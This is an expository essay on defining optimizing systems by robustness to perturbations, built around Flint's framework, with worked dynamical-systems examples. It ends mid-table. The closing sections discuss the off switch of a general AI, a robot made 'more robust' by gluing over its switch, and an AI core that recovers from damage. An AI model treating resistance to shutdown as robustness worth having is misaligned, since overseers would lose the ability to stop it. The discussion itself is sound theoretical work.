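# Which perturbations count when an optimizing system is defined by its robustness

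## The definition and the cases it is tested on

In engineering, optimization means making something better by some measure, such as getting a factory to produce more nails for the same money. Researchers in AI safety, and in the theoretical field called agent foundations, use *optimizer* for a system that pushes the world toward some outcome, as a chess program or a person saving for a house does. They want a definition that would apply to an unfamiliar machine, because much of the danger they see in powerful AI comes from its capacity to push the world hard in some direction. The field has not yet agreed on a formal definition. One influential approach is based on robustness and counts a system as optimizing for an outcome if it still gets there after something disturbs it. Most versions of this definition don't specify which disturbances count, though they need to.

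The standard hard case is a capped bottle of water. The cap keeps the water in the bottle, and without it the water would evaporate, or spill if someone knocked the bottle over. Almost nobody wants to say that the cap is optimizing for water in the bottle, and *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, lists the cap among the difficult cases that any definition has to deal with.

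### Comparing a system with its absence

An older kind of definition does make the cap an optimizer. It compares the world as it is with a world in which the system is missing or does something random. If some quantity is much higher in the actual world, the system is optimizing for that quantity. A well-known relative of this idea is the measure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all possible outcomes by how much the supposed optimizer prefers them, count those at least as good as the one that actually came about, and then compute

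$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the actual one}}.$$

An outcome in the best millionth scores about 20 bits. If water in the bottle is the preferred outcome, and without the cap each molecule could be anywhere in a room with a million times the bottle's volume, then every molecule that stays inside adds about 20 bits, and the cap's score is enormous.

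Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, raised the bottle cap as a counterexample in 2018, crediting it to his colleague Abram Demski. To Filan the cap is a rigid object, and the optimizing was done earlier by whoever designed it. Yudkowsky could exclude the cap, since he allowed talk of optimization only where no better description does without it, and "a rigid disc that fits the neck" is a better description. Filan granted this and moved on to his liver, which is far too complicated for a short mechanical description. If the liver were removed or behaved at random, its owner would stop earning and his bank balance would fall. If the rest of the body stayed the same, it's hard to think of anything the liver could do that would push the balance much higher. By the older test, the liver is therefore optimizing its owner's income. That is absurd, and the reason seems fairly clearly to be that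 the test picks out anything an outcome depends on, and a bank balance depends on many things.

The older test also misses real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well while the champion Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind him, ready to take over if he blunders or vanishes. If Filan were removed, his side would be more likely to win. The test therefore implies that he isn't optimizing to win, even though he spends the whole game working out how to win.

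One response is to define an optimizer by its internal structure instead of its effects, as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* does (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system qualifies if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The cap runs no algorithm, so it does not qualify, and the optimizer in the story is the person who searched for a tool that would hold water in. This is a clean answer, but applying it requires looking inside the system and recognizing a search there. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that they don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent pursuit of an objective, the behavior that worries them.

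### Flint's definition

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint still defines an optimizing system by its behavior. But he disturbs the system and looks at where it ends up, instead of removing it and looking at what happens to the world, as in the older test.

His definition applies to a whole physical system, which includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it works on, such as the builders and the bricks, or the computer and the number it is computing. He calls the whole an *optimizing system* and avoids calling any part of it an optimizer. A *state* is a complete arrangement of the system's parts at one moment. The system tends to move toward a small group of states, called the *target set*. The *basin of attraction* is the larger group of starting states from which it gets there if nobody interferes. The target set has to be small compared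 with the basin, since otherwise the target could include every state and every system would qualify. The system also has to keep heading for the same target set despite *perturbations*.

Flint describes his systems as physically closed, so talk of disturbing them should be read as a comparison between two histories, one in which the system runs by itself throughout and one in which someone changes something from outside partway through and the system then runs by itself from there.

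His first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess, $x = 1$, and adjusts it to make $(x^2-2)^2$ as small as possible, which happens when $x^2 = 2$. On each pass it computes the slope at the current guess, $4x(x^2-2)$, multiplies that by 0.001 and subtracts the result from $x$. The first pass moves the guess from 1 to 1.004, and after many more it settles at about 1.41421. If someone pauses the program midway and overwrites $x$ with 10, the next pass brings the guess down to 6.08, the one after that to about 5.23, and later passes bring it to the same answer. Most software doesn't recover like this. If someone overwrites a variable that a web server is using, the server will probably crash or send out the wrong page.

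Flint takes the basin here to include every number that the computer can represent, but the code printed in the essay doesn't reach the square root of two from all of them. If $x$ is overwritten with −1, the program settles on minus the square root of two. If it is overwritten with 0, the slope is zero, so the program stops at once and returns 0. With 30, the correction overshoots to about −78, and later corrections overshoot further until the numbers are too large for the computer to represent. Positive values up to about 15.8 do return to the square root of two, unless they are extremely small. The example still works for moderate positive overwrites, but "you can overwrite the estimate" isn't true of every value. As Flint acknowledges, it is also true only of the estimate. If the step size is set to 1 instead of 0.001, the estimate diverges within a few passes.

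### The seven cases

In the essay, Flint applies the definition to several examples that have since become the usual test cases, and picks a target set and a few disturbances for each.

Under Flint's definition, a ball in a valley is an optimizing system. If someone pushes it or changes its speed, it still rolls to the bottom, unless the push takes it over the rim. It won't if someone carves it into a cube, but Flint doesn't require a system to withstand every perturbation. Many people think it is too broad to call a rolling ball an optimizing system. The Dovetail group accepts the label, but calls such cases "boring optimization" and is mainly interested in agents.

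Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system qualify more strongly, because a good enough robot will also lift the ball over a barrier placed in its way. Flint sees a continuous gradient between the two cases. But the robot brings new weaknesses. A single flipped bit in its memory might disable it, and a sign change in the right place would make it carry the ball uphill.

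A tree qualifies too. Its target set contains every arrangement of trunk, branches and leaves in which the tree has reached full size. A tree that loses a branch will end up in a different member of that set, and one cut down to the base can sprout a new trunk. Flint emphasizes this example because nobody can point to the part of the tree that does the optimizing. He and Hubinger and colleagues also disagree most visibly here, since they give plants as an example of organisms that merely carry out heuristics selected by evolution, and so don't optimize.

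Billiard balls rolling around a table are not an optimizing system. Move one of them a few inches and they come to rest in a different arrangement, so there is no arrangement that the table reliably gets back to. A satellite fails less dramatically. A nudge puts it into a slightly different orbit, and nothing brings it back to the old one. (Elsewhere in the essay Flint cites a satellite as a system that loops stably within its target set. That can't be squared with this verdict, and the verdict is the better of the two, because an ideal orbit exerts no pull on the orbits next to it.)

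Whether the billiard table counts as an optimizing system depends on the choice of target as well as disturbance. It does not count if the target is one particular resting arrangement, but it does if the target is every state in which all the balls have stopped, since friction will stop them wherever anyone puts them.

Flint says the capped bottle does not meet the definition because its basin and target set are the same. Both contain exactly the states in which the water is inside the bottle, so the system never moves from a larger set into a smaller one. He also notes that the system doesn't recover when perturbed, since a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. He adds that this is the same reason restated, because a bottle that recovered its stray molecules would have a basin larger than its target set.

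I would be easy to miss how much depends here on the stray molecule.

A capped bottle keeps its water in when it is shaken, tipped over or warmed a little, and it withstands these disturbances better than most robots would. It fails only when someone moves water to the far side of the cap, which is what the cap exists to prevent. There is a good case for testing it that way, because resisting a displacement is different from recovering after one, and nearly all of Flint's examples are about recovery. But the phrase "despite perturbations" doesn't include that distinction, which comes from Flint's choice of examples.

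Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimizer. A person working to make money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system whose target set is the states in which the person's bank balance is high. The liver is a necessary part of this system. Flint compares asking whether the liver does the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This avoids the absurd verdict that the liver is an optimizer, but his definition applies only to whole systems, so it doesn't tell someone inspecting a single neural network whether that network is an optimizer.

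### What "despite perturbations" leaves out

In each of these cases Flint chose the disturbances as he went: shoves for the ball, pruning for the tree, a displaced molecule for the bottle. Written with that choice showing, his robustness condition is:

> System $S$ is robust for target $P$ against class $D$ if, for every perturbation $d$ in $D$, $S$ still reaches $P$ after $d$.

Here $P$ is the target set and $D$ is the *perturbation class*, the set of perturbations that the definition requires the system to withstand. A claim that a system is robust is true or false only once $D$ is specified, just as "taller" needs something to compare against. The same ball in the same valley is robust for the valley floor against shoves that leave it inside the rim, but not if $D$ also includes alterations made with a chisel.

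If $D$ contains every possible perturbation, nothing is an optimizing system, because vaporizing the valley is a perturbation. If robustness against any one class is enough, everything with a suitable target qualifies. For example, changing the color of a billiard ball in mid-roll doesn't affect where any of the balls stop. So when Flint writes that the billiard table has no robust dimensions at all, he presumably means dimensions that affect the motion. His remarks on the square-root program also suggest this, since he stresses that overwriting the estimate changes every later step but not the answer. That restriction is sensible, but a great many classes satisfy it.

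Flint does propose a way of grading robustness, by the number of dimensions along which a system tolerates change and the size of the change it tolerates along each. (He grades systems on other things too, including whether a microscopic change could give them a new target.) To use the grading, someone still has to decide which dimensions to count. Fixing $D$ comes down to answering these questions:

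- **What does the perturbation change?** Moving the ball changes the state of the system. Reshaping the valley changes the rules by which the state evolves.
- **How much does it change?** The square-root program recovers when someone overwrites its estimate with 10, and not when they overwrite it with 30.
- **Where does the change fall?** The robot copes with a displaced ball. It may not cope with a displaced bit in its own memory.
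- **For how long?** A shove is over in a moment, while a wind blowing up the slope keeps pushing as the ball tries to roll down. The time allowed for recovery matters as well. Any sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays, so Flint suggests asking only whether it tends toward its target up to some time $T$.
- **Must the system survive all of $D$, or most of it?** Suppose that one bit flip in a thousand disables the robot. The system then fails if the requirement is "all" and passes if it is "most". "Most" also needs a way of weighting one perturbation against another, and "all" does not.

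## Kicks, lasting pushes and changes of law

In a review of Flint's essay, AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant, so nobody needs to choose a perturbation class. A system will necessarily keep moving toward its target, she says, as long as the disturbance leaves it inside its basin. She thinks Flint defined what mathematicians call an *attractor*, a set of states toward which a system evolves from a range of starting points. Flint accepts most of this, describing the two concepts as very close in *The ground of optimization*.

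Her argument has four steps:

1. What a system does next depends only on its present state.
2. A kick replaces the present state $x$ with another state $y$ and changes nothing else.
3. So from the kick onward, the system does what it would have done if someone had started it at $y$.
4. If $y$ lies in the basin, a system started at $y$ reaches the target, because that is what "basin" means.

A system survives a single kick exactly when the kick leaves it inside its basin, so there is no choice to make about which kicks count. Most of Flint's examples are single kicks. For instance, overwriting the square-root estimate with 10 halfway through a run has the same effect as starting the program at 10.

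Step 1 requires a full description of the state. Suppose the square-root program stopped after 10,000 passes. Overwriting the estimate with 10 just before the last pass would make the program return 6.08, although a run started at 10 gives the right answer. The number of passes left is therefore part of the state. If we judge a system only up to some time $T$, as Flint suggests, the time left is also part of the state, because a kick shortly before $T$ leaves too little time to recover.

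### A push that lasts

The argument stops working when the disturbance continues, and one of the simplest systems that shows this has a single number $x$ as its state. It follows the law

$$x' = -x + x^3,$$

where $x'$ is the rate at which $x$ changes, and its target is 0. Between 0 and 1, $x$ is larger than $x^3$, so the state falls toward 0. Between −1 and 0 it rises toward 0 in the same way. It stands still at exactly 1 and −1, and beyond them it runs off to infinity. The basin is therefore everything strictly between −1 and 1.

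The state recovers from a single kick to 0.9. With $w = 1/x^2 - 1$, the law gives $w' = 2w$, so $w$ grows by a factor of $e^{2t}$ in time $t$ and $x$ shrinks toward 0. From 0.9, $x$ falls to 0.60 after one time unit, 0.27 after two and 0.014 after five.

Now add a constant push $c$ in the positive direction, so that $x' = -x + x^3 + c$. The law pulls the state back with strength $x - x^3$. This pull is strongest where its slope, $1 - 3x^2$, is zero, which is at $x = 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.577$. Its strength there is

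$$\frac{1}{\sqrt3} - \frac{1}{3\sqrt3} = \frac{2}{3\sqrt3} \approx 0.385.$$

If $c$ is larger than 0.385, the push exceeds the pull everywhere between 0 and 1. The state climbs past 1, and from there the original law carries it away even if the push stops. With $c = 0.4$, the climb from 0 to 1 takes about 17 time units. Step 3 of Kosoy's argument fails because the system no longer follows the law that defined its basin.

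Kosoy could reply that she promised recovery only if the disturbance doesn't drive the system out of its basin, and that a push of 0.4 does. But a push of 0.3 doesn't drive it out, and the system still fails to reach the target. The state climbs to 0.339, where push and pull balance, and stays there until the push stops. Anyone who wants to count this as success has to widen the target or judge the system only after the push has ended. While it lasts, the push also moves the point of no return from 1 to 0.786, so the system can no longer recover from a kick to 0.9.

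The basin also doesn't determine which pushes are too strong. Doubling the speed of everything, so that $x' = 2(-x + x^3)$, leaves the basin unchanged, but the system can now withstand pushes up to 0.77. Yu and Wang (2026), in *From Flows to Maps*, call this limit the *intensity of attraction*, which is the largest push that can act indefinitely on a system starting at its attractor without getting it out of the basin. They measure it as a rate, in distance per unit of time, whereas the width of a basin is a distance. By their criterion, a state can't leave a region if the law pulls inward everywhere on the region's edge more strongly than the push can act outward, even if the push varies over time. For the original cubic law, the pull at both ends of the region between −0.577 and 0.577 is 0.385, so a push that stays weaker than that can't get the state out.

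### Kicks that keep coming

A disturbance can also consist entirely of kicks that would each be harmless alone. Suppose the state starts at 0 and kicks of +0.6 arrive at regular intervals. The first kick moves the state to 0.6, well inside the basin. Whether later kicks push it out of the basin depends on how far it falls back between kicks.

Just after some kick the state is at a point $y$ between 0.6 and 1. If it falls by less than 0.6 before the next kick, it ends up higher than $y$. The time it takes to fall from $y$ to $z = y - 0.6$ follows from the growth of $w$:

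$$t = \frac12 \ln \frac{1/z^2 - 1}{1/y^2 - 1}.$$

The fall between $z$ and $y$ takes a long time when $z$ is near 0 or $y$ is near 1, because the pull is weak there. The fall is quickest when the pull is equally strong at both ends, since otherwise shifting the stretch toward the end with the stronger pull would shorten the time. Setting $y - y^3 = z - z^3$ and dividing by $y - z$ gives $y^2 + yz + z^2 = 1$. With $y = z + 0.6$ this becomes $3z^2 + 1.8z = 0.64$, so $z = 0.251$ and $y = 0.851$. The fall between them takes 1.83 time units.

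If the gap between kicks is longer than 1.83, a state at 0.851 falls by more than the 0.6 that a kick adds, so the next kick leaves it below 0.851. A state that starts lower can't overtake it, so a system starting at 0 never rises above 0.851. With a gap of 2, the system settles into a cycle, falling from about 0.75 just after each kick to 0.15 just before the next. If the gap is shorter than 1.83, no state can fall by 0.6 before the next kick, and every kick leaves the system higher than the last one did. With a gap of 1.5, the first five kicks take it to 0.60, 0.77, 0.86, 0.95 and 1.15, after which it does not return.

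Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics*, prove the general rule for one-variable systems whose pull has a single peak: the critical gap is the shortest time in which the system can recover from one kick, over all stretches of that length. Applied to the cubic law, it gives:

| Size of each kick | Gaps must be longer than | Average push at that gap |
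|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.383 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.372 |
| 0.6 | 1.83 | 0.327 |
| 0.9 | 4.03 | 0.223 |

Tiny, frequent kicks behave like a constant push, and the last column approaches 0.385 as they shrink. As the kicks grow toward 1, the necessary gap between them grows without limit, which gives the case of a single kick. For kicks of intermediate size, the average push doesn't determine whether the state is ejected. Kicks of 0.6 every 1.7 time units average 0.353 and eject the state, but a constant push of 0.353 does not.

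The same thing happens in models of harvesting. *Continuation of fixed points and bifurcations from ODE to flow-kick disturbance models* (Meyer, Fusco and colleagues, 2023) describes a population that grows by $x' = x(1-x)$. The population survives a steady harvest of 0.24 and survives losing 0.096 every 0.4 time units, but collapses if it loses 0.6 every 2.5 time units, even though the average harvest rate is the same in all three cases.

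The 2018 study also compares two model fisheries with the same stable population (100 kilotonnes) and the same collapse threshold (20 kilotonnes). Their basins and their recovery rates near the stable population are identical. One grows more slowly at populations between the threshold and the stable level, and for any given interval between harvests, it can withstand only smaller harvests than the other. Under Kosoy's argument, the two would be equally robust.

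Longer gaps between kicks always help a system with one variable, but not necessarily one with two. In a model of Atlantic Ocean circulation from the same study, the current regime survives pulses of meltwater 0.1 time units apart but collapses when they are 1 unit apart. As the state recovers from a pulse, it first swings away from the target, so the later pulse hits when it is farther away. A perturbation class therefore can't be defined on the assumption that less frequent kicks are milder.

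### Changes of law

Carving Flint's ball into a cube stops it from rolling to the valley floor, but needn't move it or alter its speed. If the state consists of position and velocity, carving can leave the state unchanged while changing the law that takes each state to the next one. The original basin was defined under the old law, so it may not hold under the new one.

The cubic system shows the same effect. Halving its pull toward 0, so that $x' = -0.5x + x^3$, shrinks the basin to the interval between −0.707 and 0.707. A state at 0.8 that was returning to 0 after an earlier kick now moves away from it without another kick. If the sign of the first term flips, even a state resting at 0 will leave for good after the slightest kick. Changes of law overlap with lasting pushes, because a constant push that never ends is a new law with $c$ added to it.

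*Structural stability* is a mathematical notion of robustness to changes of law. A law is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to it leaves the overall pattern of trajectories the same, up to a continuous stretching of the state space. A change is small if it alters both the rates and their slopes only slightly. The cubic law is structurally stable on any bounded range that includes its three resting points. The graph of $-x + x^3$ crosses zero at a nonzero slope at −1, 0 and 1, so a slightly altered graph still crosses zero three times, near the same points and in the same directions.

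Under the law $x' = -x^3$, the basin of 0 is the whole line, so the system recovers from every kick, but it is not robust to changes in the law. If a term $ax$ is added, 0 repels nearby states and is no longer a target, however small the positive number $a$ is. With $a = 0.01$, every state other than 0 settles at 0.1 or −0.1.

Structural stability isn't quite what Flint needs, because he requires the *same* target set and a structurally stable system may move its target a little. For example, adding a constant 0.1 to the cubic law moves the resting point from 0 to 0.101, which is harmless if the target is "near 0" but a failure if the target is exactly 0. Structural stability also sets no size for "sufficiently small", as Yu and Wang note when they contrast it with intensity. Intensity does set a size, and it covers changes of law as well. According to *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021),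 a survey of ways to measure resilience, if a new law differs from the old one by less than the intensity, there is a bounded region that contains the attractors of both laws and that trajectories of the new law never leave.

### When recovery from kicks is enough

Kosoy's argument would be nearly as good as she thinks if recovery from kicks guaranteed some resistance to lasting pushes. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, has results on when that guarantee holds.

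A system that recovers from every kick can still fail under a weak lasting push. Suppose a clock hand moves clockwise at speed $1 - \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is its angle past twelve. The speed is zero at twelve and positive everywhere else, so the hand settles at twelve from any position. Its basin is the entire dial, and it recovers from any kick. If a constant clockwise push adds 0.01 to the speed, the speed is never zero, and the hand goes around forever, taking about 44 time units per lap. Any constant clockwise push, however weak, keeps the hand from settling.

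But a tiny kick past twelve sends the hand all the way around before it comes back. *Asymptotic stability* rules this out. In the global version that Sontag gives in *Stability and Stabilization*, the distance from the target must stay below a bound that depends on the size of the initial displacement, shrinks to zero with time, and is small when the displacement is small. Kosoy's comparison with attractors helps her, because the usual definition of an attractor also requires nearby states to remain nearby, and the hand doesn't meet that requirement. If the words "despite perturbations" are cut from Flint's definition and nothing replaces them, though, the hand satisfies the definition.

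Asymptotic stability guarantees some resistance to pushes. A target is *totally stable* if, for any tolerance, sufficiently small kicks combined with sufficiently small lasting pushes keep the state within that tolerance forever. Asymptotic stability implies total stability for laws that don't change with time, a classical theorem usually credited to the Soviet mathematician Malkin. The proof uses the idea that gave 0.385. An asymptotically stable target is surrounded by arbitrarily small closed surfaces on which the law points inward everywhere. The inward pull has some smallest value on each surface, and a push weaker than that can't move the state across.

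The theorem promises only that the state stays close to the target, and only for a state that starts close to it. Consider

$$x' = -\frac{x}{1+x^2} + u,$$

which *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023) uses as a warning. Without the push $u$, every starting point leads back to 0. But the pull is strongest at $x = 1$, where it equals 0.5, and fades away farther out. With $u = 0.1$, a state that starts at 0 settles at about 0.1, while one that starts above 9.9 runs off to infinity. *Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows* (2023) gives the exact threshold for any constant push between 0 and 0.5, namely $\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4u^2}}{2u}$. At $u = 0.01$ it is just under 100. So no lasting push is small enough to be safe from everywhere in this basin, although the basin is the whole line.

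One of two ways to repair the guarantee is to let the permitted disturbance depend on the system's state. *On robustness, input-to-state stability and backstepping for stochastic differential equations* (2026) proves that global asymptotic stability survives any disturbance below a certain margin, which varies with the state and falls to zero at the target. In the example, the state would still reach 0 exactly if the push at each point were less than half the pull.

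The other way is to demand more of the system. *Input-to-state stability* requires that

$$|x(t)| \le \beta(|x(0)|, t) + \gamma(\text{largest size of } u),$$

where $\beta$ fades with time, as it does in asymptotic stability, and $\gamma$ is zero for a zero push and grows with its size. The effect of the starting point wears off, and what remains is an error limited by the push. The law $x' = -x + u$ meets this condition, with an error no larger than the largest push. A weaker version requires the same bound only for pushes below some fixed size, and the fading pull fails even that.

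A system can recover from every kick without being input-to-state stable. Sontag's example is $x' = -x + (x^2+1)u$, which returns to 0 from any starting point when $u = 0$. Under a constant input of $u = 1$ it becomes $x' = x^2 - x + 1$, which is always positive, and the state goes from 0 to infinity in about 2.4 time units.

### Writing the law into the state

Kosoy has a better reply than any of these theorems. She can say that whoever drew up the examples left something out of the state. Take the constant push. Let the state be the pair $(x, c)$, with

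$$x' = -x + x^3 + c, \qquad c' = 0.$$

Switching on the push now means changing $c$ from 0 to 0.4, which is a kick, so step 3 holds again. For a push that ends, the state also has to include the time $s$ left to run, which falls steadily to zero, when the push stops. A kick from $(0, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 0.4, 10)$ lands inside the basin of the enlarged system, because the original state is still below 1 when the push stops. A kick to $(0, 0.4, 20)$ lands outside. For a wind that keeps changing, the state has to include the wind's whole future course. If the state includes coordinates for the ball's shape, carving the ball into a cube is also a kick.

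It is legitimate to treat reshaping the ball as a change of state, and this fits Flint's text well. His states already include the ball's shape, and carving the ball doesn't change the laws of physics.

Treating disturbances as part of the state turns the choice of a perturbation class into a choice of state space and of which states are possible. For any perturbation class $D$, we can add a label to the state that says which disturbance in $D$ is acting. The system is then robust against $D$ exactly when every labeled state that those disturbances can produce lies in the basin of the enlarged system. Conversely, the choice of state space determines which changes count as kicks. For example, leaving out a coordinate for wind excludes wind from the class, while including one requires specifying which winds are possible.

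Flint's two examples, the ball in a valley and the same ball with a robot, show that the choice of coordinates still affects which system ranks higher. He gives both the same basin, which is every place in the valley where the ball could start. If "despite perturbations" is redundant and the state is the ball's position, the two are equally good optimizing systems. Flint ranks the robot higher because it copes with barriers, which are changes in the ground. To recover his ranking, Kosoy has to add a coordinate for barriers. She could equally well add coordinates for the robot's memory, but that would introduce many states from which the ball never reaches its target.

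Including every atom in the state doesn't settle which perturbations count either. No basin in that space contains every state, so the definition can require only that the basin be broad, and judging breadth requires a way to compare perturbations as different as a chisel mark and a gust of wind.

Kosoy thinks an agent is more than an optimizing system as Flint defines it, because an agent can learn. In her view, this lets it steer a whole class of universes toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. A class of universes is a class of laws, so her account also requires someone to choose which laws to include.

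## Small and large perturbations

Flint grades a system's robustness by the number of dimensions, or state variables, along which it tolerates disturbance and by the size of the disturbance it tolerates along each. In one of his examples, a self-driving car is robust along the dimension of position, because it still reaches its destination if someone moves it to another part of the road, but it isn't robust to changes in the memory cells that hold critical parts of its code.

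Both measures sound like facts one could read off a system, but they depend heavily on how one describes it.

### Counting the variables

The trouble with the count shows up in a puck that slides along a line while friction slows it in proportion to its speed. Its state is a position $x$ and a velocity $v$, with

$$v' = -gv, \qquad x' = v,$$

where $g$ is the strength of the friction. The velocity fades as $v_0e^{-gt}$ and the puck covers a total distance of $v_0/g$, so it comes to rest at $x_0 + v_0/g$. With $g = 0.5$ per second, a puck that starts at 2 meters per second slides four meters.

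If the target is "at rest", both $x$ and $v$ are robust, because friction stops the puck however large the perturbation to either. If the target is "at rest at the four-meter mark", neither variable is robust to even the smallest perturbation. Moving the puck by 10 centimeters shifts its stopping place by 10 centimeters, and speeding it up by 0.1 meters per second shifts it by 20 centimeters. So Flint's count for this puck is two with the first target and zero with the second.

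The puck is a textbook example of *semistability* in control theory. Bhat and Bernstein (2003) use a similar particle to explain the concept in *Nontangency-Based Lyapunov Tests for Convergence and Stability*. A resting state is semistable if a system that starts near it stays near it and settles at a stable resting state, possibly a different one. An aircraft in level flight behaves similarly. After a sideways disturbance, the tail brings the nose back into line with the direction of travel, but the plane generally ends up on a slightly different heading.

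In *The ground of optimization*, Flint says he hasn't discovered whether dynamical systems theory studies attractors that operate along only some dimensions. Kosoy found the remark confusing because such attractors are completely standard. One branch of the theory studies them under the name *partial stability*, which *Partial Exponential Stability Analysis of Slow-fast Systems via Periodic Averaging* (2019) traces to Lyapunov's work of 1892. The definition in *Robust stabilization of discrete-time linear systems requires nonlinear dynamic feedback* (2026) divides the variables into two groups. A system is stable with respect to one group if, for any tolerance, those variables stay within it forever when they start close enough to zero, whatever values the other variables have. If they also tend to zero from every starting state, the stability is global and asymptotic. The puck satisfies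 this for $v$, because $v$ only shrinks and $x$ doesn't affect it.

By the same reasoning, every variable of Flint's billiard table is robust if the target is "all balls at rest". With sixteen balls, the table has 64 variables, two for each ball's position and two for its velocity. Flint's claim that the table has no robust variables holds only if the target is one particular arrangement and only one variable is disturbed at a time.

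The puck shows why. The quantity $c = x + v/g$ stays constant as the puck slides, since $x$ grows exactly as fast as $v/g$ shrinks, and it equals the position where the puck will stop. If someone moves the puck a meter forward and at the same instant reduces its velocity by 0.5 meters per second, $c$ doesn't change, so the puck still stops at the four-meter mark. If we describe the puck by $c$ and $v$ instead of $x$ and $v$, then $v$ is a robust variable, and the count for "at rest at the four-meter mark" rises from zero to one. Billiard balls also have coordinated kicks that leave their final resting arrangement unchanged. As long as no ball falls into a pocket, the states that lead to a given resting arrangement form a 32-dimensional surface in the 64-dimensional state space. Nobody could find the right kicks without working through every collision, but they exist, and a count of dimensions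 that depends on which coordinates we choose isn't a property of the table.

Even a good count of dimensions wouldn't measure a system's strength. In Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization*, the number of dimensions along which a system optimizes is only one measure among several, and a system that optimizes along very few can be arbitrarily strong by the others. Dovetail hopes to build powerful AI safely by limiting the dimensions along which it optimizes. A robot that only puts one vase back in its place affects few variables, though it may have to cope with disturbances to thousands.

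### Variables that reset themselves

A commenter on Flint's essay found an easier way to inflate the count: add dummy variables to any system's state, with a rule that sets them all to zero after each time step. The system recovers from any change to a dummy, so a thousand dummies add a thousand robust dimensions. The basin of attraction also grows, while the target set stays the same size. The commenter also gives a less artificial example, a program that only sets a variable to zero repeatedly. Making the variable larger makes the program look like a stronger optimizer.

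The commenter suggests choosing the simplest description of the system, but suspects that the answer would still depend on what one takes to be simple. The forum post *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* instead proposes comparing the basin and the target by probability rather than size. If a system was likely to end up in the target anyway, getting there isn't much of an achievement, however few states the target contains.

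Suppose we add ten dummies that can each be on or off, and the target has them all off. If each is on half the time, the target has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and the dummies add 10 bits to the system's score. If each is on only once in a thousand times, the target has a probability of 0.99, and they add about 0.014 bits. So using probabilities removes the inflation if someone supplies a distribution in which the dummies are rarely disturbed, but a distribution over disturbed states is close to what we were missing in the first place.

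### What passes if the perturbations are small

Real objects have variables that behave much like dummies. Another commenter asked whether a metal bar is an optimizer, since any uneven temperature in it evens out unless the bar gets hot enough to vaporize. In an insulated copper bar ten centimeters long, the unevenness falls by almost two-thirds about every nine seconds. The heat only moves around within the bar, so the average temperature never changes and has the same role as $c$ does for the puck. A uniform temperature is therefore a robust target, but a uniform temperature of 20 degrees isn't.

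If we divide the bar into 100 slices, 99 independent temperature differences shrink to zero. With 1,000 slices, 999 do. By Flint's count, a bar divided into enough slices scores higher than any self-driving car.

The same commenter pointed out that the bottle cap also meets the definition if the target is its own shape, because it springs back from a slight bend. It fails only for larger bends, which leave a crease. The commenter liked the definition but worried about applying it to AI, because it wouldn't distinguish a program that pursues a dangerous goal from one that happens to keep some trivial quantity, such as the average size of a network's weights, within a fixed range.

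Flint could try to exclude the bar the way he excludes the universe as a whole. The universe tends toward disorder, but he says that its target is not small compared with the basin, because nearly all possible arrangements are already disordered. The same is true of the bar if we count arrangements of its atoms, but it is also true of the ball in the valley. As a 100-gram ball rolls down from a height of one meter, its energy turns into heat, which at room temperature multiplies the number of atomic arrangements by about $2^{3 \times 10^{20}}$. Counting atomic arrangements therefore excludes both the bar and the ball, while counting only the bar's temperatures or the ball's position includes both.

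Flint would probably count both as optimizing systems. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether adding a large black hole to a galaxy makes the galaxy an optimizing system for an even larger black hole, and Flint said it does. He compared the galaxy to a ball rolling down a hill and acknowledged that his definition isn't yet a good definition of agency.

### The off switch

Ngo's more serious objection is that a tiny change can turn a powerful optimizer into something that doesn't optimize at all. His example is flicking the switch that turns off an artificial general intelligence. He concludes that we can't measure the size of perturbations in an interesting way without first knowing which parts of the system are doing the optimizing.

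A robot whose goal is to keep a vase in a certain spot will find the vase and bring it back if someone carries it to another room, but one touch of a finger on the off switch stops it. If we grade the robot by the smallest disturbance that defeats it, it scores worse than the metal bar. Gluing a cover over the switch raises the score a great deal without making the robot any better at looking after vases. A sensible grade would leave out the switch, and the natural reason for leaving it out is that it controls the part that does the optimizing. But Flint's definition is supposed to work without identifying such a part.

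Ngo would rather define optimization by the computation a system performs, such as using abstractions to plan toward a goal. He admits that his first attempt wrongly excludes evolution, but thinks "it's better to be vaguely right than precisely wrong."

Flint doesn't contest the point about the switch in his reply. He says he would love to hear more about the computational approach, but he insists that a definition should pick out systems that "get back on track" after someone pushes them. He suggests to another commenter that brittleness is a feature of current AI designs, and that people could build an AI whose core recovers from damage.

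He also proposes in the thread to grade a system by how small its target set is compared with its basin. He could use this measure to answer Ngo, but doesn't. Every state with the switch on has a matching state with the switch off, so the switch cuts the basin roughly in half. On a logarithmic scale, that lowers the robot's grade by one bit, out of what may be thousands.

A large basin can have an edge very close by. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (2015) warns that a basin may stretch to infinity in one direction and be narrow in another, so that its area is infinite but its resilience is limited. The paper suggests measuring the distance to the edge in a direction of interest, or the shortest distance over the directions one anticipates. Either measure requires choosing a class of perturbations, and that choice determines whether the switch is included.

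Ngo's conclusion would follow if every workable measure of size made the switch a small change. Here are four candidates, applied to the switch and to someone lifting a one-kilogram vase by a meter. The figures for the switch are rough estimates for an ordinary one, and the probabilities are invented.

| Measure of size | Lifting the vase | Flicking the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved | 1 meter | 5 millimeters |
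| Energy supplied | 10 joules | 0.015 joules |
| Bits changed in a record of the state | 6 | 1 |
| Improbability, if it happens on one day in 32 or one day in 1,024 | 5 bits | 10 bits |

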